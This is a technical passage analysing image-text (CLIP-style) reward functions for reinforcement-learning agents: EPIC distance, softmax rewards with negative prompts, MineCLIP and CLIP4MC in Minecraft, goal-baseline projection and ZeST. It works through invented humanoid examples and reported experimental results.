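An image-text score is trivial to convert because it depends only on the frame the agent reaches. If $m$ is the average score, the standard form is $R(s') + \gamma m - m - \gamma m$, which simplifies to $R(s') - m$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the scores can be used in the formula without conversion. Scoring single frames also avoids a problem raised in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which is that the conversion evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data.

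The ground truth for a goal task is a label, 1 for frames that show the goal and 0 for the rest. Rocamonde and colleagues show that the correlation then becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,\big(\text{mean score of goal frames} - \text{mean score of other frames}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of goal frames and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores. Irrelevant variation increases $\sigma$ without separating the two means, so it lowers the correlation. The example shows this when kneeling is the goal and every frame counts equally.

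| Score | EPIC distance, all four frames | EPIC distance, without the close-up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Raw cosine × 100 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Raw cosine minus baseline cosine | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Softmax reward | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Thresholded reward | 0 | 0 |

The raw cosine's EPIC distance doubles when the set includes the close-up, and subtracting the baseline cosine reverses the increase. Multiplying by 100 has no effect. EPIC distance can therefore reveal irrelevant variation but not a narrow range. A score that varied only in the sixth decimal place would have the same EPIC distance as that score stretched to run from 0 to 1.

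Comparing rewards with a yes-or-no label also penalizes scores that rise gradually. Without the close-up, the raw cosine ranks the frames correctly, but its distance from the label is 0.26 because it scores crouching above standing, while the label is 0 for both. The thresholded reward matches the label perfectly, but a robot that has never knelt can't learn from it whether crouching is progress.

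The result also depends on which frames are in the set. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a randomly moving agent and practically zero on an expert's, because neither agent went near the spot often enough to reveal the difference. Mixing the two sets of behaviour raised the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage ended with an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The close-up corresponds to that spot in the humanoid task, and a test set that omits it makes the raw cosine look safe.

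For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues collected frames from every checkpoint of their most successful kneeling run with the largest CLIP model, and one of them labelled each frame. The frames show both clumsy and skilled behaviour, but they may not include those that an agent trained with a smaller model would seek out because that model scores them too highly.

They also claim that, for goal tasks, the quality of the best policy depends entirely on the correlation. The four-frame example contradicts this. The raw score correlates positively with the label, at 0.42, but the best policy under the raw score is to stand close to the camera. This happens because the agent looks for the highest score it can reach, while correlation compares averages.

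Gleave and colleagues do prove an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by learning from the wrong reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$K$ is at least 1 and grows if the test set underrepresents transitions that the best policies use. $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and goal frames as a quarter of the set, the limit is at least 160 times the distance. But the discounted return from a reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed 20, so the limit is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125. All the distances in the example are well above that, except the thresholded reward's.

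The distance is more useful in experiments than this limit suggests. In the same maze, two learned rewards with distances of 0.036 and 0.069 produced nearly expert agents, while two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor ones. For the kneeling humanoid, the distance fell steadily as the CLIP model grew, but only the largest model's reward taught the robot to kneel. The distance put the models in a sensible order but didn't show how low it must be for an agent to learn from the reward.

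## What does comparing the goal with other prompts do?

The softmax reward compares the goal prompt with other prompts, as CLIP does with captions during training, whereas the raw reward scores the goal prompt alone. The designer writes a fixed list of N prompts containing the goal prompt and the negative prompts, and the agent's reward is the softmax probability of the goal prompt.

### From a list of prompts to one number

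Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the embeddings of the prompts, with $u_1 = g$ for the goal. For a frame with embedding $s$, the reward is

$$P = \frac{\exp(s \cdot g/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s \cdot u_j/\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{N}\exp\big((s \cdot u_j - s \cdot g)/\tau\big)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by $\exp(s \cdot g/\tau)$ gives the second. The second form contains only differences between cosines, so anything in the picture that raises all N cosines by the same amount doesn't change the reward. This cancellation, which also left the level of CLIP's scores arbitrary, is useful here.

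If the baseline prompt is the only negative prompt, the sum has one term and

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s \cdot g - s \cdot b)/\tau\big)}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the two cosines are equal and flattens towards 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the four frames have the following values.

| Frame | Goal cosine minus baseline cosine | Divided by 0.01 | Softmax reward |
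|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | −0.010 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Crouching | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Kneeling | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Standing, closer to the camera | −0.010 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The subtraction removes the close-up's advantage, so it no longer scores highest. The small temperature then magnifies the remaining differences, increasing the dynamic range from 0.035 to 0.61.

The effect of the close-up cancels exactly only because, in this invented example, it raises both cosines by 0.035. If it raised the goal cosine by 0.035 but the baseline cosine by 0.025, the robot could increase its reward from 0.27 to 0.50 by walking up to the camera. The temperature magnifies any irrelevant difference that remains after the subtraction as much as it magnifies the difference made by kneeling.

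Clutter shows what the subtraction can and can't do. Clutter at right angles to both prompts shrinks both cosines by the same factor. In the earlier example, it lowered the kneeling robot's raw score from 0.270 to 0.265, but it lowers the softmax reward only from 0.881 to 0.877. Clutter that pushes the embedding in a random direction doesn't cancel so neatly. Compared with its typical effect on the raw score, its effect on the difference between the two cosines is larger or smaller by the factor

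$$\lVert g-b\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\,g \cdot b}$$

The example's prompts have a cosine of 0.85, which gives a factor of 0.55, so the comparison removes nearly half of this noise. If the cosine is below 0.5, the factor is greater than 1 and the comparison adds noise. A baseline prompt should therefore resemble the goal prompt in everything except the goal.

### The reward formula from Minecraft

The best-known softmax reward comes from the video game Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained a CLIP-type model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 snippets of Minecraft videos and the narration that goes with them. It embeds the agent's last 16 frames together, as one short video. For the task of shearing a sheep, the goal prompt is "shear a sheep" and the negative prompts can include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The reward is

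$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

If the video matched all N prompts equally well, each would get a probability of 1/N. Fan and colleagues subtract this chance level from the goal's probability and set negative results to zero because they consider probabilities below chance too uncertain to use.

With two prompts, the chance level is 0.5, and the example's rewards become 0 for standing, 0.12 for crouching and 0.38 for kneeling. Partial success now counts for less. A robot that kneels for four steps out of ten and stands for the rest earns more than one that crouches for all ten, whereas under the plain softmax reward it had to kneel for six. However, the agent gets no reward for progress below the chance level, such as a rise in the goal probability from 0.1 to 0.4. With a long list of prompts, the agent can earn a reward even when the goal prompt isn't the best match. With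 32 prompts, for example, the chance level is 0.03, so a goal probability of 0.20 earns 0.17 even if another prompt has 0.70.

The correction made a large difference in the game. The table gives the success rates of agents trained with and without it, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Probability minus chance, cut off at zero | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% |
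| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% |

The runs varied a lot (the standard deviation for milking was 37 percentage points), but the gap for hunting a cow is too large to be noise. In the hunting tasks, killing an animal ends the episode, so subtracting a constant from the reward can change the best policy, which it couldn't do if all episodes had the same length. With four prompts and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that received the chance level of 0.25 at every step could collect a discounted total of almost 25 by leaving the animals alone. This may be why the plain probability did so badly, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the cut-off at zero.

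These agents also received a reward for completing the task. Across eight such tasks, Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between agents trained with MineCLIP and agents trained with hand-written rewards. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The MineCLIP agents did better at hunting cows (83.5% against 48.3%) and worse at shearing sheep (12.1% against 52.3%).

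When Fan and colleagues replaced MineCLIP with ordinary CLIP, the agents failed all eight tasks in every test. In one task, fighting a spider, agents rewarded only for success won 47.8% of the time, so CLIP's score was worse than no guidance there. The researchers suspect that CLIP failed because Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones. A softmax amplifies any differences the encoder finds, including wrong ones.

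### What CLIP4MC measured

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, kept the formula and changed the encoder. They found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target animal is in view, so the agent has little reason to approach it. Their own model, CLIP4MC, learns to give higher scores when the target is closer and looks larger. To teach it this, the training program sometimes swaps the matching video for a random one if the animal named in the narration fills less than 2% of the image. The probability of a swap rises towards 0.5 as the animal looks smaller.

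The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps of a cow hunt and correlated the reward with the log of the cow's apparent size. They also trained agents with CLIP4MC, the official MineCLIP, and a version of MineCLIP that they had retrained on cleaner data.

| Reward model | Correlation with cow's size | Milk a cow | Hunt a cow | Hunt a sheep | Hunt a pig | Hunt a chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
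| CLIP4MC | 0.81 | 84.5% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 30.6% | 26.1% |
| MineCLIP, retrained | 0.66 | 84.4% | 17.3% | 33.0% | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| MineCLIP, official | 0.62 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Each success rate is an average over four training runs, with standard errors of up to 18 percentage points, so the differences for sheep could be due to chance. The advantage over the official model is clearer for pigs and chickens. Milking was equally easy with all three models. A cow stands still to be milked but flees when attacked, so hunting requires repeated chases. A reward that rises with every step towards the animal therefore helps more with hunting than with milking.

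Unlike the robot's apparent size in the humanoid example, an animal's apparent size in a hunt measures progress. Whether a softmax keeps this information depends on which other prompts the goal is compared with. Walking up to a cow should raise the cosine of "hunt a cow" more than that of "hunt a sheep", so the reward goes up when those two are compared. It should raise the cosine of "milk a cow" about as much as that of "hunt a cow", so comparing those two would barely change the reward.

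Agents that hunted chickens with the official MineCLIP tended to look at the sky, which suggests that the sky earned a high reward. Jiang and colleagues blame training videos whose narration didn't match the picture. The softmax may have made this worse because its probabilities always add up to 1. Even when a picture fits none of the prompts, one of them must get a high probability, and a small accidental lead is enough to decide which.

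In these experiments, the agent also received a reward of 100 for completing the task, and the researchers multiplied the softmax reward by 0.1. They had tried multipliers of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 with each of the three models on two tasks, and 0.1 worked best in five of six cases. With this multiplier and a discount factor of 0.99, the softmax part of the return can't exceed 10. The success rates therefore measure how well the softmax reward guides an agent towards a larger reward that the simulator supplies.

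Jiang and colleagues trained agents to dig a hole using only the softmax reward. The simulator has no test of success for this task, so they scored the agents with the official MineCLIP. The agent trained with CLIP4MC scored far higher than a random agent, but MineCLIP shares most of its design with CLIP4MC and could share its errors.

### Choosing the temperature

With two prompts, a small increase in the difference between the cosines raises the reward by that increase times

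$$\frac{P(1-P)}{\tau}$$

This slope is largest at $P = 0.5$, where it equals $1/(4\tau)$, so a temperature above 0.25 compresses the difference. A very low temperature causes saturation, with most frames ending up on the flat parts of the curve.

| Temperature | Standing | Crouching | Kneeling | Kneeling minus standing | Crouching's share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.007 | 50% |
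| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.612 | 58% |
| 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99% |

At a temperature of 1, the softmax reward varies less than the raw cosine. At 0.001, its range is as large as possible, but a crouching robot already gets 99% of the reward increase it would get for kneeling, so it has almost no incentive to kneel. A saturated softmax would also explain why Jiang and colleagues saw a high MineCLIP reward that hardly changes once the animal is in view.

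CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 is a natural first guess, but it was tuned in training to tell apart 32,768 captions of unrelated pictures. A designer can instead set the temperature from the agent's own frames. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, do this for a logistic function that weights a bonus in simulated driving. They take 500 unlabelled frames from an agent acting at random and compute each frame's margin, the average cosine to the desirable prompts minus the average cosine to the undesirable ones. They centre the curve on the median margin and set its steepness from the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the margins. With their settings, the temperature is 0.91 times that range, so a frame one interquartile range above the median gets a logistic value of 0.75.

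If the humanoid's margins had an interquartile range of 0.015, the rule would give a temperature of 0.014. But a randomly acting robot hardly ever kneels, so frames of kneeling could lie far outside the range that set the temperature, on the flat part of the curve. An earlier paper, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), describes such a failure in one of its driving tests, where the margins bunched up on the flat part of the curve and the weighting stopped having any effect.

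The right temperature also depends on the number of negative prompts. Suppose there are 31 instead of one, each with the same cosine as the baseline prompt. At a temperature of 0.01, the kneeling robot's reward drops from 0.88 to 0.19, the crouching robot's to 0.05 and the standing robot's to 0.01. Going from standing to crouching now earns 21% of the gain from going from standing to kneeling, down from 58%. Adding prompts shifts the whole curve, so a designer who lengthens the list has to choose the temperature again.

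### Choosing the negative prompts

For negative prompts, designers mostly use the agent's other tasks (as in Minecraft), a neutral description of the scene, or a description of an opposite state, such as "a humanoid robot standing". Other tasks are already written and describe things that can happen in the environment, but they may leave out the states in which the agent spends most of its time. A neutral description covers those states, but it also fits the goal state, which limits how much higher the goal prompt can score. An opposite gives a sharper contrast along one dimension but doesn't cover states that differ from the goal in other ways.

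A negative prompt that is too distant from the scene makes the comparison useless. If "a bowl of soup" has a cosine of 0.12 with every frame of the robot, the goal prompt's cosine is at least 0.12 higher in each frame. At a temperature of 0.01, all four frames get a reward above 0.99999, including the one in which the robot is just standing.

Leaving out a state the agent can reach is harder to notice. Suppose the list contains only "a humanoid robot kneeling" and "a humanoid robot standing", but the robot can also lie on the floor. The cosines are again invented.

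| | Cosine to "kneeling" | Cosine to "standing" | Softmax reward | Cosine to "lying on the floor" | Softmax reward with all three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.92 | 0.240 | 0.88 |
| Lying robot | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.97 | 0.280 | 0.05 |

With two prompts, the robot gets a higher reward for lying down than for kneeling, because lying looks even less like standing. Raw cosine similarity ranked the two poses correctly, but the comparison reversed them. A third prompt corrects the order, but the designer has to think of it. Designers can find missing prompts by training an agent, watching it and adding a description of any unwanted behaviour. If the program saves the image embeddings, rescoring old frames against the longer list takes only a few dot products per frame.

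Prompts that are too similar to the goal split its probability. If "a humanoid robot on its knees" is added to the goal and baseline prompts and has the same cosines as the goal prompt, the reward for kneeling falls from 0.88 to 0.47, and no frame can get more than 0.5. Lists of tasks often contain partial synonyms. For example, "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" describe the same video until the agent uses its bucket or its sword. If two prompts both describe success, the program can add their probabilities.

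Negating the goal is a poor way to write its opposite. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP often gives a sentence and its negation similar embeddings, so that "no dog" matches pictures of dogs. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tests for the same weakness, partly with pairs of generated pictures that differ in whether a certain object is present. "A humanoid robot that is not kneeling" would therefore match much the same pictures as the goal. "A humanoid robot standing" is a better opposite because it names something visible in the picture.

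The list of negative prompts should also stay the same during training. If the program drew new ones at every step, an unchanged kneeling pose could earn 0.88 against the baseline prompt and nearly 1 against the bowl of soup. For this reason, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* draws its negative prompts at random from the task set but keeps them fixed throughout training. Fresh draws would not ruin the task, since the agent would learn to maximise the average reward over all possible lists, but they would add noise unrelated to its actions. The drawback of a fixed list is that if it is missing a prompt it needs, the agent has all of training to find a way to exploit the omission.

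A language model could help write the list. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) classifies images when only some of the classes are known. It gives ChatGPT the known class names and asks which others the dataset is likely to contain. A similar request could produce a list of poses that a simulated robot might end up in, though a language model with no data from the simulator may miss the odd poses that a learning agent discovers.

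*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) instead uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to adjust the instruction given to a reward model, so that the model makes fewer false positives on them but still recognises the real successes. Agents trained with the adjusted instructions did better across a range of simulated robot tasks, and the method also worked on a real robot. The method tunes the task description, but one could choose negative prompts by the same test.

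*S²COPE* (2026) avoids negative prompts altogether. It trains a model to describe images and rewards each description with the logarithm of a softmax in which the competitors are other images:

$$R = \log\frac{\exp(t \cdot s/\tau)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(t \cdot s'/\tau)}$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of the description, $s$ is the embedding of its own image, and the sum runs over all images in the batch. A vague description that fits every image equally well gets a low reward. This method doesn't require a handwritten list, but the reward depends on which images are in the batch.

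### Subtracting without the softmax

A designer can also subtract the cosines and leave out the exponentials:

$$r = \alpha\,(s \cdot g) - \beta\,(s \cdot b)$$

When both weights are 1, the weighted difference is the same difference that the two-prompt softmax contains, so the two rewards always rank frames in the same order. They differ in how much the reward rises with each improvement. The plain difference gives the same extra reward for every 0.01 gained, however far along the robot is, and never saturates. But it keeps the small range of the raw scores, so the designer may have to scale it up.

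With unequal weights, a shift $k$ in both cosines no longer cancels completely and changes the reward by $(\alpha-\beta)k$. With weights of 1 and 0.5, kneeling earns 0.145, and the close-up earns 0.1325, slightly more than crouching at 0.130. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the driving method VLM-RL uses a weighted difference of this kind.

The lack of a ceiling can also strengthen the incentive for the wrong behavior. In the example with the missing prompt, the difference is 0.035 for lying down and 0.025 for kneeling, so lying down earns 40% more reward. Under the softmax, it earns only 5% more. The best policy is wrong in both cases, but under the softmax the agent has much less incentive to switch from kneeling to lying down once it has learned to kneel.

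A plain difference between cosines suits methods that follow the reward's gradient directly, because the gradient of a saturated softmax is close to zero. Zhang and Chen (2026) use such a difference to edit images in *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*. Their reward is the edited image's cosine with the description of the desired image minus its cosine with the description of the original. They recommend it when the first cosine alone doesn't move the image clearly away from the original. Two reward models trained on human preferences gave similar results, but Zhang and Chen don't report a test of the difference against the single cosine.

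Another option is to score the desirable and undesirable prompts separately. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming object that a softmax over both sets of prompts forces the two totals to add up to 1, although a designer may want a reward and a separate measure of danger. In their racing simulator, agents had a return of 63.9 with separate scores and 21.6 with the softmax. But these returns include the image-text bonus itself, as their later paper points out, so the comparison mostly measures the size of the bonus. With separate scores, a frame with a cosine of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.0625, which comes to 62.5 over a 1,000-step episode regardless of how the car drives.

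### A probability of what?

The main objection to the softmax reward is that it looks like the chance that the agent has succeeded but isn't. For an ideal encoder, one can work out what it is. Such an encoder's cosine equals a constant plus 0.01 times the logarithm of $p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})/p(\text{text})$. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals $p(\text{image}\mid\text{text})/p(\text{image})$. In a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, the constant and $p(\text{image})$ both cancel, which leaves

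$$P = \frac{p(\text{image}\mid g)}{\sum_j p(\text{image}\mid u_j)}$$

The softmax reward is the probability that the frame belongs to the goal prompt, assuming that it belongs to exactly one prompt on the list and that all of them were equally likely beforehand. Neither assumption holds for an agent, which can reach states that no prompt describes and almost never reaches the goal early in training. Suppose one frame in a thousand shows the robot kneeling. A softmax reward of 0.88 corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of kneeling, but combining these with starting odds of 1 to 999 gives only a 0.7% probability that the robot is kneeling.

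One reply is that the agent doesn't need a true probability, only a number that is higher in better states. This answers the point about starting odds, because with two prompts, different starting odds shift the curve left or right, which changes the reward for partial success but not the order of any two frames. The point about missing states still stands, because the lying robot outranked the kneeling one due to what the list left out, and shifting the curve wouldn't have corrected their order.

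Subtracting the chance level doesn't help with missing states either, since the lying robot's 0.97 is far above chance. Tetteh and Fleming accept the objection, saying their logistic score is "not a probability of safety". They use only its distance from the midpoint, to measure how clearly the prompts disagree. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by making the reward for real success far larger than the softmax part. That works only if the simulator can detect success, and people describe goals in words mainly because it often can't.

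Where it can't, a designer can test the list on labelled frames. These should include some from an agent already trained on the softmax reward, because that agent has had the most opportunity to find states the list leaves out.

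## What does projecting onto the direction from baseline to goal do?

Goal-baseline projection uses the same goal and baseline prompts as the two-prompt softmax and draws a line through their embeddings. If the baseline is "a humanoid robot" and the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the image's embedding should move from the baseline towards the goal as the robot kneels. The method keeps the image's position along this line and shrinks or discards the rest of its embedding.

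### The formula and a simpler form of it

Let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$, and let $\text{proj}_L s$ be the point on it nearest to the frame's embedding $s$. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\rVert^2$$

The strength of the projection, $\alpha$, is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the entropy coefficient. The formula moves the frame's embedding a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the line $L$, then measures its squared distance from the goal prompt. The paper calls $L$ the line "spanned by" the two embeddings. $L$ has to be a line, although two vectors strictly span a plane, because the paper also says that $\alpha = 1$ removes everything at right angles to $g-b$, which is true only for a line.

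The formula becomes easier to read after a little algebra. Let $d$ be the unit vector pointing from $b$ towards $g$. The difference $s-g$ has a part along the line, of signed length $p = (s-g)\cdot d$, and a part $q$ at right angles to it. The projection leaves $p$ alone and multiplies $q$ by $1-\alpha$, so the squared distance is

$$p^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Because $s$ and $g$ have length 1, the full squared distance between them is $2(1-s\cdot g)$, and therefore $\lVert q\rVert^2 = 2(1-s\cdot g)-p^2$. Substituting this gives

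$$R = 1-(1-\alpha)^2(1-s\cdot g)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^2\big)\big((s-g)\cdot d\big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the last term vanishes and the reward is the raw cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, the middle term vanishes, which leaves $R_1 = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}p^2$. Any value in between gives a weighted average of the two, in which the raw cosine has weight $(1-\alpha)^2$. That weight falls quickly, from 64% at $\alpha = 0.2$ to 25% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8.

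Writing out $p$ shows what full projection measures:

$$R_1 = 1-\frac{\big((1-g\cdot b)-(s\cdot g-s\cdot b)\big)^2}{4\,(1-g\cdot b)}$$

With full projection, the reward depends on the frame only through $s\cdot g-s\cdot b$, its cosine with the goal minus its cosine with the baseline. The reward rises with this gap until the gap reaches $1-g\cdot b$, and then falls. In the humanoid example, that limit is 0.15, far above the kneeling frame's gap of 0.020. A frame like this could reach the limit only if the two prompts were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.997. Below the limit, full projection ranks frames exactly as the two-prompt softmax does.

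### The four frames again

The table gives the reward at four strengths, including two that Rocamonde and colleagues tested on the humanoid.

| Frame | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.240 | 0.498 | 0.843 | 0.957 |
| Crouching | 0.255 | 0.511 | 0.851 | 0.965 |
| Kneeling | 0.270 | 0.523 | 0.860 | 0.972 |
| Standing, closer to the camera | 0.275 | 0.521 | 0.848 | 0.957 |

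Full projection removes the close-up's advantage completely, as the softmax does. A weak projection is enough to rank kneeling above the close-up. Their order changes at $\alpha = 0.14$, although at 0.2 the close-up's reward is still almost as high.

Full projection shrinks the reward's dynamic range from 0.035 for the raw cosine to about 0.015. Near a gap of zero, the formula turns each 0.01 of gap into 0.005 of reward, whichever two prompts the designer chose. The typical reward also rises from about 0.25 to 0.96. As a result, a robot that stands still receives 98.5% of the reward a kneeling robot receives, up from 89%. In the earlier choice between a standing and a kneeling frame, with an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the best policy would pick kneeling 54% of the time instead of 57%. Projection removes irrelevant variation but doesn't widen the range, so a designer who needs a wider range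 has to subtract a constant from the reward and then multiply the result.

The kneeling frame's reward of 0.97 is high because full projection removes most of the distance between the frame and the goal prompt, not because the two almost match. The squared distance between them is 1.46, of which only 0.056 lies along the line from the baseline prompt to the goal prompt. The rest, which projection drops, comes from whatever separates images from texts in general and from everything in the picture unrelated to kneeling. If the baseline prompt is at 0 on the line and the goal prompt at 1, the standing frame is at 0.47 and the kneeling frame at 0.57, so the agent can change the frame's position by a tenth of the line's length. Both frames are near the middle because a picture is about equally far from the two sentences.

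For small gaps, $R_1$ is nearly a straight line, so the whole method comes close to a weighted difference between the two cosines:

$$R \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1+(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\,(s\cdot g) - \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\,(s\cdot b)$$

The weights are 0.82 and 0.18 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.58 and 0.42 at 0.6, and 0.5 each at full projection. The projection therefore determines how much of the baseline cosine to subtract. It changes the relative spacing of the rewards only slightly, unlike a softmax with a small temperature. Crouching receives 53% of the gain from standing to kneeling at full projection, compared with 50% under the raw cosine and 58% under the softmax at a temperature of 0.01.

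### What the experiments found

Rocamonde and colleagues first plotted the reward against a single measure of progress. In CartPole, this was the pole's angle, with the goal prompt "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline prompt "pole and cart". The reward peaked at the upright position for every projection strength, and projection hardly changed the curve.

In MountainCar, the goal prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline prompt was "a car in the mountain". With the simulator's plain graphics, the reward plotted against the car's horizontal position peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was too irregular to guide an agent well. With projection and realistic textures on the car and mountain, the curve became smooth, and at higher projection strengths it resembled the hill itself. That shape suits the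 task because the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car has to rock between the two slopes, and a reward that follows the height of the ground also rewards it for backing up the slope opposite the goal.

Agents then learned CartPole and the textured MountainCar with 100% success at most strengths, but no agent learned MountainCar with the plain graphics. This is good evidence that the encoder has to recognise the scene before any transformation can help. It is weaker evidence for projection, because success at most strengths doesn't show which strength is best, and the CartPole curve was fine without projection. It is also unclear whether these agents learned from the image-text score alone, because the appendix mentions a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the hilltop without making clear which agents received them.

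Projection lowered the EPIC distance for the kneeling humanoid with all four encoders, and the reduction was largest with the small ones. The researchers also report that most intermediate projection strengths did better than either 0 or 1.

We don't know whether a lower distance would have produced a better robot. With the largest encoder, the success rate was already 100% without projection, so projection could not have raised it. The three smaller encoders, which had failed completely, would be the obvious test, but Rocamonde and colleagues don't report their success rates at different projection strengths. The main humanoid results all used $\alpha = 0$, which means no projection.

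For the three poses that the humanoid hadn't fully learned, the researchers trained agents at projection strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and judged the results by eye. The agents did about as well at 0.2 as without projection, and worse at 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers suggest that projection may help small encoders more than large ones, or that its improvement to the reward may be too small to show in the agent's behaviour. Either could explain why weak projection made no difference, but not why stronger projection made the results worse.

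### Why one text direction can miss what matters

The choice of baseline prompt may have contributed to the harm. Rocamonde and colleagues used "a humanoid robot" as the baseline for all eight poses, including the one with the goal prompt "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips". The direction from this baseline to this goal covers both standing up and putting the hands on the hips. A robot that only stands up moves part of the way along it, and standing is probably the larger visible change. A stronger projection relies more on this direction, so it may have mainly rewarded standing. With the baseline "a humanoid robot standing up", the two prompts would differ only in the position of the hands. The researchers used the first prompts they thought of, so they didn't test this.

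Even with well-matched sentences, the direction comes entirely from text. It represents how adding the word "kneeling" changes the text encoder's output, including the effects of a longer sentence and of whatever else tends to appear in captions with that word. Pictures of a kneeling robot may not differ from pictures of a standing one in that direction. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may not capture all the relevant information, so they tune $\alpha$ instead of fixing it at 1.

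Keeping part of the raw cosine protects against some mistakes. In the earlier example with a missing prompt, the softmax scored a robot lying on the floor above a kneeling one. Full projection makes the same mistake, but the raw cosine ranks the two poses correctly. If the prompts for kneeling and standing also have a cosine of 0.85, kneeling gets the higher reward at any projection strength below 0.59. The close-up, with its different baseline prompt, required a strength above 0.14. Neither threshold would carry over to a real task, but together they show that an intermediate strength can work better than either extreme because the raw cosine and the gap misrank different frames.

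A straight line also poorly describes tasks whose stages look unrelated. A robot arm has to reach the handle before it can open a drawer, but a picture of the arm at a closed drawer may look no more like "drawer open" than a picture of the arm at rest. A designer could split the task into stages with a line for each, or take the direction from pictures.

### Subtracting the first frame as well

An older method, ZeST (zero-shot task specification), compares a change in the image with a change in the text. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*. The user describes both the initial state and the desired state, for example a closed microwave and an open one. The program subtracts the embedding of the initial description from that of the desired one, and the embedding of the episode's first frame from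 that of the current frame. It then measures how similar the two differences are. The initial description has the same role as the baseline prompt.

Let $s_0$ be the embedding of the first frame. If a dot product measures the similarity, the reward is

$$(s-s_0)\cdot(g-b) = (s\cdot g-s\cdot b)-(s_0\cdot g-s_0\cdot b)$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the two cosines, minus that difference at the start of the episode. For a humanoid that starts standing, the rewards for the four frames are 0, 0.015, 0.030 and 0. Since the subtracted value is constant throughout the episode, subtracting the first frame removes no more irrelevant variation than subtracting the baseline prompt does. It sets the starting reward to zero, which leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length.

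It can also make learning harder. A robot that starts an episode crouching earns only 0.015 for kneeling, half of what it would earn if it had started standing. An agent that sees only the current frame can't tell which reward it will get.

Cui and colleagues tested two other measures that do change the order of frames: the cosine between the two changes and the straight-line distance between them (L2 distance). The cosine divides by the size of the image change, so tiny movements can score highly. If the kneeling frame has a cosine of 0.9 with the first frame, the cosine between the changes is 0.12. A twitch that leaves the frame almost identical to the first (a cosine of 0.999) but widens the gap by 0.005 scores 0.20. Distance has the opposite problem, because any large change in the image increases it. The squared distance is 0.30 for a robot that hasn't moved and 0.44 for one that kneels,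 so a reward for small distances would teach this robot to stand still. Kneeling would earn more reward than standing still only if its frame had a cosine above 0.97 with the first.

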